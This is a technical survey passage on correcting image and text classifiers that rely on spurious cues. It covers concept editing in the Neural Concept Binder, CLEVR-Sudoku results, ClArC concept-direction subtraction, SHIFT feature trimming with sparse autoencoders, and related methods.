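But the classifier had already reached 99.9% before the feedback, even though pentagons and circles shared a slot in some networks. It could presumably use small differences between the codes that a person looking at the slots would miss, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the slots match a person's concepts. Codes for the same concept became almost identical after the feedback, which is more direct evidence of a match.

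The simulated user also taught the network a new shape, the half-circle, by assigning it to an unused slot. To preserve the old concepts, the researchers trained the network to keep giving earlier images the same codes.

### Choosing the features that define a concept

Medical records contain hundreds of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures, but a psychiatrist thinks in broader terms such as anxiety. In *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020) let the user decide which codes belong to each concept. A concept is present if the record contains at least one of its codes, and a weighted sum of the concepts determines the prediction.

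The user starts each list with one code, such as "generalized anxiety". The algorithm then proposes other codes for the user to accept or reject. For each proposal, it finds the 5% of codes that would most improve the prediction, then picks the one the user seems most likely to accept, based on earlier answers about codes that occur in similar records. A user would probably accept the drug lorazepam for anxiety and reject "other insomnia", even if insomnia would make the concept a better predictor.

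The test used a simulated user who accepted any code on a list the researchers had written in advance. One task was to predict which patients would receive an atypical antipsychotic within a year of their first antidepressant. After ten proposals per concept, the learned concepts agreed with the prepared definitions 77.8% of the time, compared with 59.8% when the simulated user labelled whole records. The predictions were right 60.6% of the time, while a random forest, a standard method without readable concepts, reached 67.0%. The gap was much wider for restaurant reviews, at 78.0% against 93.5%.

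The model is less accurate, but the user knows exactly what each concept contains. A concept is defined entirely by its list of accepted codes, so a rejected code cannot affect it. An accepted code can still be misleading, and Lage and Doshi-Velez leave open how reliably real people would accept or reject codes.

### Accepting or rejecting altered images

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses counterexamples instead of importance scores. An image generator alters a picture until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher then compares the original and altered pictures and decides whether the alteration changed the property that matters.

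Suppose a classifier has learned to recognize blond people from photographs that include hardly any blond men. The generator might edit a picture of a blond woman to show a blond man, which changes the classifier's answer to "not blond". The teacher rejects this because the hair is still blond. The new picture goes into the training data with the label "blond", and the classifier is retrained.

The table gives the average accuracy over four groups (each class with and without the cue), so a model that relies on the cue scores badly.

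| Task | Misleading cue | Before | After | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1% | 94.5% | 78.6% |
| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% |
| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7% | 79.1% | 77.5% |
| Cancer in tissue slides | Hospital | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Growing ovarian follicles | Follicle size | 65.9% | 83.9% | 79.8% |

A heat map also would not show that a model relies on follicle size. Growing follicles have more layers of cells and are usually larger, so a map that highlights the follicle is consistent with the model using either cue. An altered picture in which the follicle shrinks but does not otherwise change reveals the reliance on size.

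In most of the experiments, the teacher was a second network trained on data without the artificial cue. A person was the teacher only for the simple squares, with a weaker cue than in the table. The person's feedback improved the classifier, but less than the network teacher's did. A teacher who answered at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, so careless feedback can do serious damage.

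### Acceptable explanations from a model that still uses the cue

Training a model to give better explanations may change its explanations without stopping it from using the cue. This happened to the ordinary network on CLEVR-Hans3. After feedback, its heat maps clearly highlighted the relevant objects, but test accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point. Checking only the heat maps would have given the false impression that the correction had worked.

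The two-module model did better, gaining almost ten points of accuracy on images where the cues no longer predicted the class. A change in the explanations alone could not have produced this gain. When Stammer and colleagues gave the reasoning module the true table of objects, feedback brought it close to perfect test accuracy, so most of the two-module model's remaining mistakes probably came from misread objects.

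But under the rule "never use grey", a network could still infer grey from the other colour entries. CLEVR has eight colours with an entry for each, so an object that is none of the other seven must be grey. Banning every colour would prevent this for class 1 but ruin class 3, which depends on blue and yellow. The penalty also measures only the slope at the training values 0 and 1. A network whose output is flat at both values and jumps somewhere in between would incur no penalty and still use grey. Integrated gradients would detect the jump because they cover the whole path from 0 to 1. Deleting the concept direction for grey from the activations would be a more drastic remedy, since it does not depend on an explanation.

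Part-prototype networks can also replace a rejected cue with another. After a user of ProtoPDebug rejected the tree branches behind one bird species, the network learned a chain in the background instead. A penalty may also fail to remove a prototype completely. When Donnelly and colleagues retrained the last layer of a network with a penalty on the weights of rejected prototypes, those prototypes still kept some weight. Proto-RSet guarantees that a removed prototype has no weight, but other prototypes can take over its role. In one example, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another. If that second prototype responds partly to the same square as the first, the network still relies on the cue.

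The counterexample method similarly depends on its image generator, because a teacher cannot reject a cue that never appears in the altered pictures. With a different generator, accuracy stayed at its starting values of 51.1% on the squares and 55.3% on the tissue slides. Bender and colleagues propose judging the corrected model by the share of alterations the teacher accepts, but this score also misses any cue that is absent from the altered pictures.

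Test images without the cue provide a more independent check. They are easy to make for CLEVR-Hans because its designers chose the cue. For the follicles, the researchers had to discover that size was a problem before they could make such images.

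## Merging, deleting and adding concepts in the Neural Concept Binder

The CLEVR-Hans model could name "grey" and "cube" because its designers had trained it on scenes with labelled objects. Without labels, a network can still sort objects into groups, but it may create two groups for purple, or one that mixes red and grey. One reason, according to *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026), is that methods that learn without labels often look for properties that vary independently, while many human concepts go together, as "apple" and "red" do. Wolfgang Stammer, first author of the CLEVR-Hans paper, and three colleagues therefore designed the method in *Neural Concept Binder* so that a person can look through the groups after training and reorganise them.

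### From a picture to a list of symbols

The Neural Concept Binder consists of an encoder and a table. The encoder, an existing network called SysBinder, first uses Slot Attention to divide the image into slots, as the CLEVR-Hans model did. For each part of the image, the slots' shares of attention add up to 1, so a larger share for one slot leaves less for the others. The encoder then divides each slot into blocks, each of which ideally holds one factor of the object, such as its colour or shape.

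To encourage this, the encoder builds each block from a limited set of learned vectors. Let the rows of the matrix $M^j$ be the vectors available to block $j$, and let $D$ be their length. The encoder replaces the block's current content $s$ with

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{s\,(M^j)^T}{\sqrt{D}}\right) M^j$$

The softmax function turns the similarities between $s$ and the vectors into positive weights that add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average of the vectors. All objects share the same vectors for block $j$, which helps that block represent the same factor in each of them.

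Training needs only unlabelled images, and nobody specifies which block should represent colour. A decoder redraws each image from its encodings, and training reduces the squared difference between the redrawn and original pixels.

The researchers built the table, called the retrieval corpus, by encoding images that each showed a single object and then running a clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN on each block separately. HDBSCAN finds dense groups of encodings separated by sparser regions, without the number of groups being set in advance. Each group gets a symbol such as A3, where the letter stands for the block and the number for the group. The corpus stores each group's average encoding and some typical members, all paired with the group's symbol.

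For block $j$ of object $i$ in a new image, with encoding $z_i^j$ and stored pairs $(e_l^j, v_l)$, the rule of taking the nearest entry's symbol is

$$c_i^j = v_{l^*}, \qquad l^* = \arg\min_l \lVert z_i^j - e_l^j \rVert$$

The Neural Concept Binder represents each object in a CLEVR scene with at most 16 symbols instead of 2,048 numbers. To check how much information the symbols keep, the researchers trained decision trees to identify an object's properties. With 2,000 labelled examples, the trees were right 97.3% of the time from the symbols and 98.9% from the original numbers. With only 20 examples, the symbols did better, at 88.6% against 79.1%. When the researchers replaced the clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, with the simpler k-means, the symbols' accuracy with 20 examples fell to 73.5%.

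The clustering produced far more concepts than a person would list. CLEVR objects come in three shapes, eight colours, two sizes and two materials, but a single block could contain 50 concepts, and a few contained many more. Some of those encoded an object's position, which varies continuously and has no natural groups.

### Four ways to inspect a concept

The Binder supports four kinds of inspection to help a person interpret the symbols.

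| Inspection | Question it answers | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit | What are some examples of this concept? | Stored members of the group, or other images with the same symbol |
| Comparative | Why does this object have concept H5 and not H1? | Examples of both concepts |
| Interventional | What if this object had concept H1? | A redrawn image in which an encoding from H1 replaces the object's own |
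| Similarity | Which concepts are close to this one? | Concepts whose encodings lie near each other |

"Neural Concept Binder" gives examples from CLEVR-Easy, a simpler version of CLEVR in which every object is large and metallic. In one block, three groups of stored members showed clear shapes and a fourth was hard to interpret. In another block, which held colours, one group was unclear and two others, numbers 9 and 10, both looked purple.

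To find out whether a group of purple cubes stands for the colour or the shape, a person can put one of its encodings into an image of a green sphere and redraw the image. A purple sphere means the group stands for the colour, and a green cube means it stands for the shape. When the researchers swapped encodings in the shape block, an encoding from a different concept changed the object's shape, and one from the same concept did not.

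### Merging the two purples

To merge concept $m$ into concept $b$, the system searches the block's stored pairs and changes every $(e, m)$ to $(e, b)$, leaving the encodings unchanged. As an invented example, suppose the colour block's encodings have two dimensions and the corpus contains three entries.

| Stored encoding | Symbol | Colour a person sees |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | 9 | Purple |
| (3, 4) | 10 | Purple |
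| (3.5, 3) | 6 | Blue |

A new purple object has the encoding (2.8, 3.9). Its distances from the three entries are about 1.80, 0.22 and 1.14, so it receives the second entry's symbol, 10. If the person merges 10 into 9, the second entry becomes ((3, 4), 9). It is still the nearest entry, so the object now receives symbol 9, like the other purple objects. Blue objects keep their symbol.

Deleting a concept means removing every pair with its symbol. In this example, deleting concept 10 would be a mistake, even though it looks redundant. The nearest remaining entry to the new purple object would be the blue one, at a distance of 1.14, so the object would receive the symbol for blue. Deletion makes more sense for a group with no recognisable meaning. A person can also delete a single pair, for instance when a green object is stored among the examples of blue.

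Some deletions needed different treatment in the experiments. If a person rejects all the concepts in a block, every encoding in that block receives the same symbol, so the block no longer carries any information. If the person rejects all but one, the rejected concepts share a single symbol, because simply removing them would have given every object the one remaining concept.

Adding means storing a new pair $(\hat{e}, m)$. The symbol $m$ can belong to an existing concept that the stored examples cover poorly, or it can be new. A new symbol can also split a group that mixes two colours, as long as the encoder places them in different parts of the group.

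### Editing the table or retraining the encoder

Training the encoder took about 108 hours of GPU time, and the clustering took a few hours on an ordinary processor. Merging concepts is a search and replace, so it can't change the encodings of other objects, as further training can.

But if the encodings of red and grey objects overlap completely in the colour block, the objects will receive the same symbol however the person arranges the entries. The encoder then needs further training, for example with labels for the concepts a person has already identified.

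A merge can also cause problems for programs that use the symbols. For example, a classifier may have learned that symbol 10 indicates a certain class. After the merge, it will never receive symbol 10 again, so someone may have to retrain it. The quality of the edits also depends on the person making them, who could be mistaken or malicious.

### Sudoku with pictures

"Neural Concept Binder" introduces CLEVR-Sudoku to test whether revisions improve performance on a task. Each puzzle is a Sudoku with pictures of objects in place of the digits. A yellow sphere might stand for 1 throughout a puzzle. Only shape and colour determine the digit in the easier set of puzzles, while size and material also count in the harder set. Each set has 1,000 puzzles with 51 filled cells and 30 empty ones.

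The system also receives between one and ten example pictures for each digit. The Binder turns the pictures into symbols, and a decision tree learns which symbols go with which digit. The tree then reads the 51 filled cells, and a standard search program completes the grid. A single misread picture can make the puzzle unsolvable. If the tree independently misread each picture 1% of the time, it would read all 51 correctly in about 60% of puzzles, since $0.99^{51} \approx 0.60$.

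Duplicate concepts are especially a problem when there are few examples. Suppose the only example of the digit 3 is a purple sphere with colour symbol 9. If a purple sphere in the grid has colour symbol 10, the tree was not trained on that symbol and may assign the cell the wrong digit.

The researchers revised three separately trained Binders for each set, once with feedback from GPT-4 and once with feedback from a simulated human. The table gives the average percentage of puzzles solved and the standard deviation across the three Binders.

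| Puzzles | Examples per digit | No revision | GPT-4 | Simulated human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 1 | 6.13 ± 4.42 | 34.61 ± 43.46 | 54.41 ± 37.40 |
| Easier | 10 | 63.21 ± 27.45 | 61.83 ± 26.10 | 70.10 ± 21.52 |
| Harder | 1 | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 1.11 ± 1.19 | 3.23 ± 4.55 |
| Harder | 3 | 12.36 ± 8.46 | 16.18 ± 11.93 | 36.19 ± 32.64 |
| Harder | 10 | 38.24 ± 26.97 | 27.75 ± 20.14 | 48.97 ± 37.13 |

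For comparison, a model trained on labelled objects solved 44.36% of the easier puzzles and 77.71% of the harder ones with ten examples. SysBinder without the retrieval corpus solved none, even though the researchers converted its encodings into symbols another way.

### Large differences between the three runs

The revisions worked much better for some models than for others, which the averages don't show. *Neural Concept Binder* also reports results that exclude models whose encoders looked faulty under similarity inspection. The individual results can be worked out by comparing the averages and spreads with and without the excluded model. With one example per digit on the easier set, the three models solved about 96%, 62% and 5% of the puzzles after the simulated human's deletions. None of them can have solved more than about 12% beforehand, so two improved greatly and the third by a few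 percentage points at most.

GPT-4's average of 34.61% is even less representative. The standard deviation is 43.46, so one model must have solved about 96% of the puzzles and the other two less than 8% each. The average gain from GPT-4's feedback in this setting therefore comes almost entirely from one model.

After the simulated human's deletions, the three models solved about 92%, 53% and 2% of the puzzles in the harder set with ten examples. The researchers excluded the last model, which raised the average from 48.97% to 72.68%. This supports their view that editing the table cannot make up for a poor encoder. But on the easier set with one example, the excluded model had solved 62% of the puzzles, and they kept the model that had solved 5%. Similarity inspection may reveal some bad encoders, but here it did not identify the worst-performing model.

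### The simulated human was a decision tree

The researchers simulated the human feedback in these tests. They trained a decision tree to predict the objects' labelled properties from the Binder's symbols, calculated how much each concept contributed to the tree's predictions, and deleted the unimportant ones. The simulated feedback never included a merge, so the gains in the last column of the table don't show whether merging the two purples would help.

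The tree also learned from the true property labels, while a person would have to judge from example pictures whether an unnamed group was useful. If two blocks both represent colour, a decision tree may rely on one and ignore the other. The procedure would then delete meaningful colour concepts that a person would probably keep.

Deleting them may nevertheless help with the Sudokus. With one example per digit, the solver's tree learns from only nine pictures and can easily rely on an accidental difference, such as the objects' positions, but fewer concepts leave fewer such differences. On the easier set, the share of misread pictures fell from 23.6% to 4.9% after the deletions. With ten examples per digit, the pictures already rule out many of these differences, and the share fell only from 1.35% to 0.95%.

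For a real person, a full inspection could be a lot of work, with dozens of concepts in each of 16 blocks.

### GPT-4 as a reviser

GPT-4 had to judge the concepts from pictures, as a person would. The researchers first asked it to list the properties visible in a set of example images. They then showed it one image containing up to 25 objects and asked it to describe each object using that list.

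A fixed rule turned the descriptions into revisions. If the examples of a concept had no property in common, the rule deleted the concept. If all the examples of two concepts shared a property, the rule merged them.

A single mistake by GPT-4 can make this rule delete a valid concept. Suppose a concept contains 25 green objects with nothing else in common, and GPT-4 names each object's colour correctly 98% of the time. It will describe all 25 correctly only about 60% of the time ($0.98^{25} \approx 0.60$), so the rule will delete the concept of green about 40% of the time. The rule can also merge concepts that should stay separate. If one group in the shape block happens to contain only red cubes and another only red spheres, the rule will merge them because all the objects are red.

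GPT-4 requested many more deletions on the harder set than on the easier one. With ten examples per digit, the share of misread pictures rose from 4.49% to 7.16%, and the share of solved puzzles fell by more than ten percentage points. The researchers attribute this damage to inconsistent descriptions, which led the system to remove or merge too much. With three examples, however, GPT-4's revisions increased the share of solved puzzles from 12.36% to 16.18%. Removing concepts probably helps at first for the same reason the simulated human's deletions did, but losing the finer distinctions lowers performance once the solver has enough examples to use them.

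A different vision model might have given better feedback than GPT-4. A more tolerant rule, such as deleting a concept only if fewer than 80% of its examples share a property, might also have prevented much of the harm. But the risk extends beyond this experiment. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) cites a study which found that concept bottleneck models trained with the help of vision-language models can learn concepts that match experts' annotations poorly, even when their final answers are accurate.

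### Adding left and right

The researchers tested adding concepts for an object's position. The encoder had recorded where each object was, but the clustering had not produced a concept for "left" or "right". A simulated person who knew which block encoded position revised it in two ways. In one, the person merged each of the block's existing concepts into either "left" or "right". In the other, the person replaced the block's entries with encodings from selected images of objects on the left and on the right.

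Both revisions made it easy for a classifier to tell the two sides apart. The second requires less inspection, because the person only has to supply examples rather than interpret dozens of small groups. The test used only one trained model, and left and right are easy to define. A concept such as "near the edge" might take more examples, since objects near opposite edges are likely to have very different encodings.

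Adding a concept this way makes explicit what the encoder already represents. If the encoder had discarded position altogether, examples of left and right would have had similar encodings, and no new entry could have distinguished them.

### Setting grey to zero

The researchers also tested the Binder on the misleading grey cubes of CLEVR-Hans, this time with one object per image. A classifier trained on the Binder's symbols was right on 99.22% of the validation images, which share the misleading colour, but on only 79.29% of the test images.

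One correction was the penalty from the original CLEVR-Hans experiments. The other, simpler correction was to set the grey concepts to zero, as if the Binder had not found them in the object, and retrain the classifier. Both reduced the classifier's reliance on grey, but zeroing worked better and doesn't require balancing a penalty against accuracy during training.

To use this correction, a person has to find every concept that represents grey. A classifier's explanation for the class of large grey cubes included grey concepts from four different blocks. One of the four concepts represents both red and grey, so setting it to zero would also remove some information about red.

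As with the earlier rule "never use grey", the retrained classifier could still infer grey from the absence of every other colour. The improvement on the test images suggests that it did not do so to any great extent. The test again used one trained model and simulated feedback, and a different classifier might infer grey this way.

### From rendered scenes to photographs

All these experiments used computer-generated objects in plain surroundings. In photographs, objects overlap, lighting changes and many properties have no clear boundaries. The researchers name the quality of the initial encodings as a main limitation of the Binder, and good encodings are harder to get from photographs. *FORLA* (2025) notes that slot methods trained only to reconstruct images can struggle with complex real ones. Newer methods therefore reconstruct the activations of a large pretrained network instead of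 the pixels.

*When Slots Compete* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which two slots cover the same object. Its method detects the overlap in their attention maps and merges the slots automatically. This combines two representations of one object in one image, whereas merging the Binder's purple concepts changes how it labels every later purple object.

Some of the Binder's instability may come from SysBinder. Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026), in *LinSlot*, separated the two tasks that SysBinder learns together, by finding objects first and their factors afterwards. They relied on the observation that changing one property moves an object's encoding in a similar direction for different objects. With one slot method on CLEVR-Easy, the shifts for the same change, such as red to blue, had an average cosine similarity of 0.66, compared with 0.22 for changes to different properties. (A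 value of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular directions.)

Gandhi and colleagues' method varied less between training runs than SysBinder did. On a harder version of CLEVR, even SysBinder's best run had trouble changing an object's size without affecting anything else. More consistent encoders might prevent some of the failures in the Sudoku tests, where no deletion could fix the worst model. But Gandhi and colleagues also tested the discovery of factors only on CLEVR-style scenes and did not test revisions by people.

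Two other methods apply related ideas to photographs. *DiCo* (2026), which finds a person's photograph from a written description, cites the Binder and splits each slot into concepts such as colour, texture and shape. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* comes from the same research centres in Darmstadt as the Binder. It uses a pretrained detector to cut out the objects in a photograph, and a system based on CLIP to describe each object with concepts from a fixed vocabulary. It then computes the answer from a weighted sum of the concepts.

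Describing the objects separately helped most on a task with logical rules, such as recognising a pair of pets. Accuracy rose from 58.84% to 68.84%, compared with 60.01% for a model that used more concepts for the whole image. On photographs of scenes such as deserts and mountains, accuracy rose by only half a percentage point.

The concepts in this system have names from the start, so people don't have to interpret unnamed groups. The names can be wrong, though, and the researchers found that small cut-outs sometimes produced unreliable concepts. No one merged, deleted or added concepts in their experiments, which measured accuracy.

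## Removing an unwanted concept from an already trained network

Most trained networks have no list of named concepts that a person could edit. If such a network relies on a watermark, someone first has to find out how its activations represent the watermark. They can compute a concept direction, or train a sparse autoencoder and look for a feature that responds to watermarks. They can then remove the concept from the activations, whereas a penalty on explanations only discourages the network from using it.

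### Subtracting a concept direction

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) introduced class artifact compensation (ClArC) for networks that have learned to recognise a class by an accidental marking, or artefact. Suppose a network has learned to classify a mole as harmless when there is a coloured sticker beside it. A person collects skin photographs with and without stickers and uses the network's activations on them at one layer to fit a unit-length concept direction $v$.

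For each new photograph, the edited network replaces the layer's activations $h$ with

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h - m)\,v$$

The product $v \cdot h$ measures how far the activations extend along the sticker direction, and $m$ is its average over photographs without stickers. The later layers keep their weights and compute the answer from $h'$.

For example, take a layer with two units and let $h = (3, 4)$, $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $m = 1$. Then $v \cdot h = 1.8 + 3.2 = 5$, which is 4 more than usual. The edit gives

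$$h' = (3, 4) - 4 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.6, 0.8)$$

Now $v \cdot h' = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1$, the usual value for a photograph without a sticker. A clean photograph with activations $(3, -1)$ already has $v \cdot h = 1$, so the formula does not change its activations.

The edit can also damage concepts that the network should use. Suppose the direction $u = (1, 0)$ represents an irregular border, a warning sign for melanoma. Before the edit, $u \cdot h$ was 3, and afterwards it is 0.6, so the network has lost most of its evidence for the irregular border. In general, the edit lowers a concept's value by

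$$(v \cdot h - m)(u \cdot v)$$

which here is $4 \times 0.6 = 2.4$. The loss is zero for every photograph only if the two directions are perpendicular, as $(-0.8, 0.6)$ and $v$ are.

The edit can also distort the activations of clean photographs. One with an especially irregular border might have activations $(4, -1)$, so that $v \cdot h = 1.6$. The edit removes the extra 0.6 as if it came from a sticker, which lowers the border value from 4 to 3.64.

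Anders and colleagues acknowledge that the method makes the strong assumption that every other concept is perpendicular to $v$. A 500-dimensional space has at most 500 mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents more concepts than it has units, some of them must therefore overlap, though the overlaps may be small.

### Tests on digits, ImageNet and skin lesions

Another version of ClArC adds the artefact to training examples from every class and retrains the network, so that the artefact no longer predicts any one class. Adding an artefact is often easier than removing it, since an opaque watermark, for example, destroys the pixels underneath.

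The researchers looked for artefacts in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, by computing heat maps for the pictures in each class and grouping similar maps. A clearly separate group suggested that the network was using an unusual cue, and a person decided whether it was an artefact. The cues included Chinese characters printed over pictures of cartons, a puzzle pattern over pictures of jigsaws, and mannequin heads in pictures of stoles.

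It is hard to tell from ordinary test accuracy whether a correction has worked, because the test pictures contain the same artefacts. Accuracy may fall because the network has stopped using them or because the edit has disrupted it. Anders and colleagues therefore compared accuracy on ordinary test pictures with accuracy when every test picture contained the artefact.

The researchers first tried the retraining version on handwritten digits, after colouring 20% of the training examples of one digit. The networks were right on about 99% of a test set with the same share of coloured digits. When the researchers coloured every test digit, some networks' accuracy fell to about 10% because they gave the same answer to everything. Further training with 20% of the examples of each digit coloured brought all the networks close to their ordinary accuracy.

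The results on 100 ImageNet classes were mixed. Adding the artefacts to the training pictures clearly helped with the Chinese characters and the puzzle pattern. When every test picture had the puzzle pattern on it, the retrained network classified about half of them correctly, while a network given the same amount of ordinary training did far worse. Adding some small watermarks had no visible benefit, probably because the network had hardly relied on them.

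The researchers then added concept directions to the activations during training, leaving the pictures unchanged. They trained only the layers after that point. The puzzle pattern was easiest to unlearn at the input, and the mannequin head at a deeper layer. The corrected networks did much better than the comparison networks for all four artefacts shown in detail when the artefact direction was added to every test input.

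But this test used the same directions as the training, so it would have succeeded even if a direction represented the wrong thing. The direction for coloured patterns on ocarinas, a type of small flute, probably did. Heat maps showed that the corrected network still relied on much of the pattern, and Anders and colleagues suspect that their examples had not captured it well enough.

They also applied the subtraction formula to skin lesions from the ISIC 2019 dataset and to photographs of faces. They describe this as suppression rather than true unlearning, because the network's weights don't change. With medical images, a specialist may need to decide what to suppress, because a non-specialist could mistake a real sign of disease for an artefact and remove it.

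### Switching off gender features with SHIFT

Fitting a direction requires somebody to suspect a cue and collect examples of it. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, proposed a method for cues that nobody has identified in advance, called Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT). It uses sparse autoencoders, which write a layer's activations as

$$h = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \epsilon$$

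Each feature has a direction $v_i$ and a strength $f_i$, which is zero for most features on any given input. The vector $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon$ is the part of the activations that the autoencoder does not reproduce. Switching off feature $i$ means setting $f_i$ to zero, which subtracts $f_i v_i$ from the activations and leaves $\epsilon$ unchanged.

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a dataset of short professional biographies. Its training split contains 257,478 biographies from 28 occupations, with each person's gender inferred from pronouns, according to *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025). Marks and colleagues trained a classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender predicts profession perfectly in this training set, so the labels don't determine which of them the classifier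 should learn. The test set contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. SHIFT first looks for the features that affect the classifier's answers. If $M$ is the classifier's error on an example, the effect of switching off feature $i$ is approximately

$$-f_i \,\frac{\partial M}{\partial f_i}$$

For instance, a feature with strength 2 and slope $-0.3$ has an estimated effect of $+0.6$, which means the error would rise without it. The slope can change as the strength falls to zero, so the researchers averaged it over ten points. They kept the 67 features with the largest effects.

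They then inspected each feature by reading the passages that activated it most and checking which words became more or less likely without it. They switched off the 55 of the 67 features that they judged irrelevant to the profession, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. Finally, they tried retraining the classifier on the original biased data with those features still off.

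The table gives the results on the balanced test set. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, with "nurse" counted as female. A classifier that ignores gender would score about 50%. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession, such as male nurses.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
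| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Choosing which features to switch off by reading them gave the same overall accuracy as choosing them with gender labels, and better accuracy for the worst-performing group. Retraining then closed the rest of the gap in overall accuracy. More training on male professors and female nurses would normally reinforce the gender cue, but the gender features stayed off throughout, so the classifier had to make better use of other information.

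The researchers needed the autoencoder because they could make sense of almost none of the individual neurons. Crowdworkers rated the most influential features 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability and the most influential neurons 36.0, but they did not decide what to switch off.

The researchers made that decision themselves, and they had built the gender cue into the training data. SHIFT does not require anyone to know the cue, but this experiment doesn't show how well it works when nobody does. The test with Yuksekgonul and colleagues' models was fairer because the participants who removed concepts weren't told the spurious feature. SHIFT's autoencoders also failed to reproduce between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations, so the edit could not remove any gender information that remainder contained.

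### An automatic version of the test

Reading dozens of features for every new autoencoder would be slow, so researchers have built a benchmark called spurious correlation removal that automates SHIFT. As *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes it, a program trains one classifier to predict profession from biased data and another to predict gender. It ranks the features by their contribution to the gender classifier and switches off the highest-ranked ones. The profession classifier is then tested on balanced data, and a higher score means the autoencoder has separated gender from profession better.

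The benchmark needs the gender labels that SHIFT was designed to do without. An autoencoder could also score well using features that a person would not recognise as gender, so a good score is weak evidence that SHIFT would work with a human judge.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) also replaced the human judge with an algorithm that used labels, and found that most of the improvement came from switching off the features. It then added autoencoders specialised in rare concepts. Their features accounted for some of the variation that a general autoencoder had failed to reproduce, so they may help with cues hidden in that variation.

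*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) also relied on human judgement but found candidate features differently. The researchers fitted a classifier that used only a few features and ranked those features by weight. They then picked out the gender features by hand and set them to zero.

### Birds without their backgrounds

People can use the same approach on image networks. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations and automatically gave each feature the closest matching name from 20,000 common English words. They then trained a classifier on Waterbirds, a dataset whose training pictures show every landbird on land and every waterbird on water. The test pictures also include the opposite combinations.

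The classifier used only five concepts for each class, so there were few to inspect. The researchers tried keeping only the bird-related concepts and, as a check, removing only those concepts.

| Test pictures | All concepts | Only bird concepts | No bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.8% | 89.4% | 60.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |
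| Landbirds on land | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.3% | 91.4% | 85.8% |

Without the bird concepts, the classifier still did well on familiar combinations of bird and background but was usually wrong on unfamiliar ones, as expected if it was judging by the background. Keeping only the bird concepts reduced its reliance on the background, but it still recognised waterbirds about 20 percentage points less often on land than on water. Some concepts with bird names may respond partly to the bird's usual surroundings.

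The names can also mislead. When Rao and colleagues removed "bridge" from the vocabulary, two features that responded to bridges were named "prague" and "lisbon" instead. Someone going by the names alone might have removed these features as irrelevant. Participants in a user study found that features that matched their names more closely also responded to more consistent sets of pictures, so a poor match could serve as a warning.

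### A permanent edit that harmed petrol pumps

Switching off a feature normally means running extra computations for every input. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, changed the weights of the network's last layer instead. Let $w_{ij}$ be the weight of activation $j$ in the score for class $i$, and let $c_j$ be the feature's contribution to that activation. To suppress the feature with strength $\alpha$, the method sets

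$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij} \cdot \max(0,\ 1 - \alpha |c_j|)$$

Flovik suppressed the main church feature in an image classifier whose classes included churches, golf balls and petrol pumps. This reduced accuracy on churches almost to zero and hardly affected the other classes.

Another feature responded to towers, on churches and on old petrol pumps shaped like columns. Suppressing it made the classifier worse at recognising petrol pumps but had little effect on churches, which the classifier could also recognise by features such as stained glass. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly, apparently because the classifier had learned to treat towers as evidence against a chain saw. Someone who checked only the accuracy on churches would conclude that the tower feature was safe to remove.

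The formula can also affect concepts that are perpendicular to the unwanted one. With $c = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\alpha = 1$, it multiplies the two weights by 0.4 and 0.2. If a class detects the perpendicular concept $(-0.8, 0.6)$ using those same numbers as its weights, an example of that concept scores 1 before the edit and 0.328 after it. Subtracting the unwanted concept's direction from the activations would leave the score at 1. The small side effects in most of Flovik's tests suggest that the main features shared few important activations. The side effects were larger, though still limited, on a dataset with 100 classes.

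Flovik also proposes a way to estimate how much a class depends on a feature. For a given picture, it finds the smallest $\alpha$ that brings the class's score to zero, leaving out the constant part of the score. If $x_j$ are the activations, this is approximately

$$\alpha_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\sum_j w_{ij} x_j}{\sum_j |c_j| w_{ij} x_j}$$

A low value means that even a weak edit could stop the network from recognising the class. Comparing these values across all classes before an edit could have given a warning about the petrol pumps.

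### Accurate probes that detect the wrong thing

A concept direction comes from a simple classifier called a probe, and researchers often assume that an accurate probe has found the right direction. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) tested this assumption with probes trained on data that did not contain the concept.

An ordinary probe for the concept "horse" was trained on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. It was then run on other pictures without horses, and 50 that it wrongly classified as containing one replaced the horse pictures in training a second probe. This second probe could learn only what tends to accompany horses or resemble them, which might include fields and fences.

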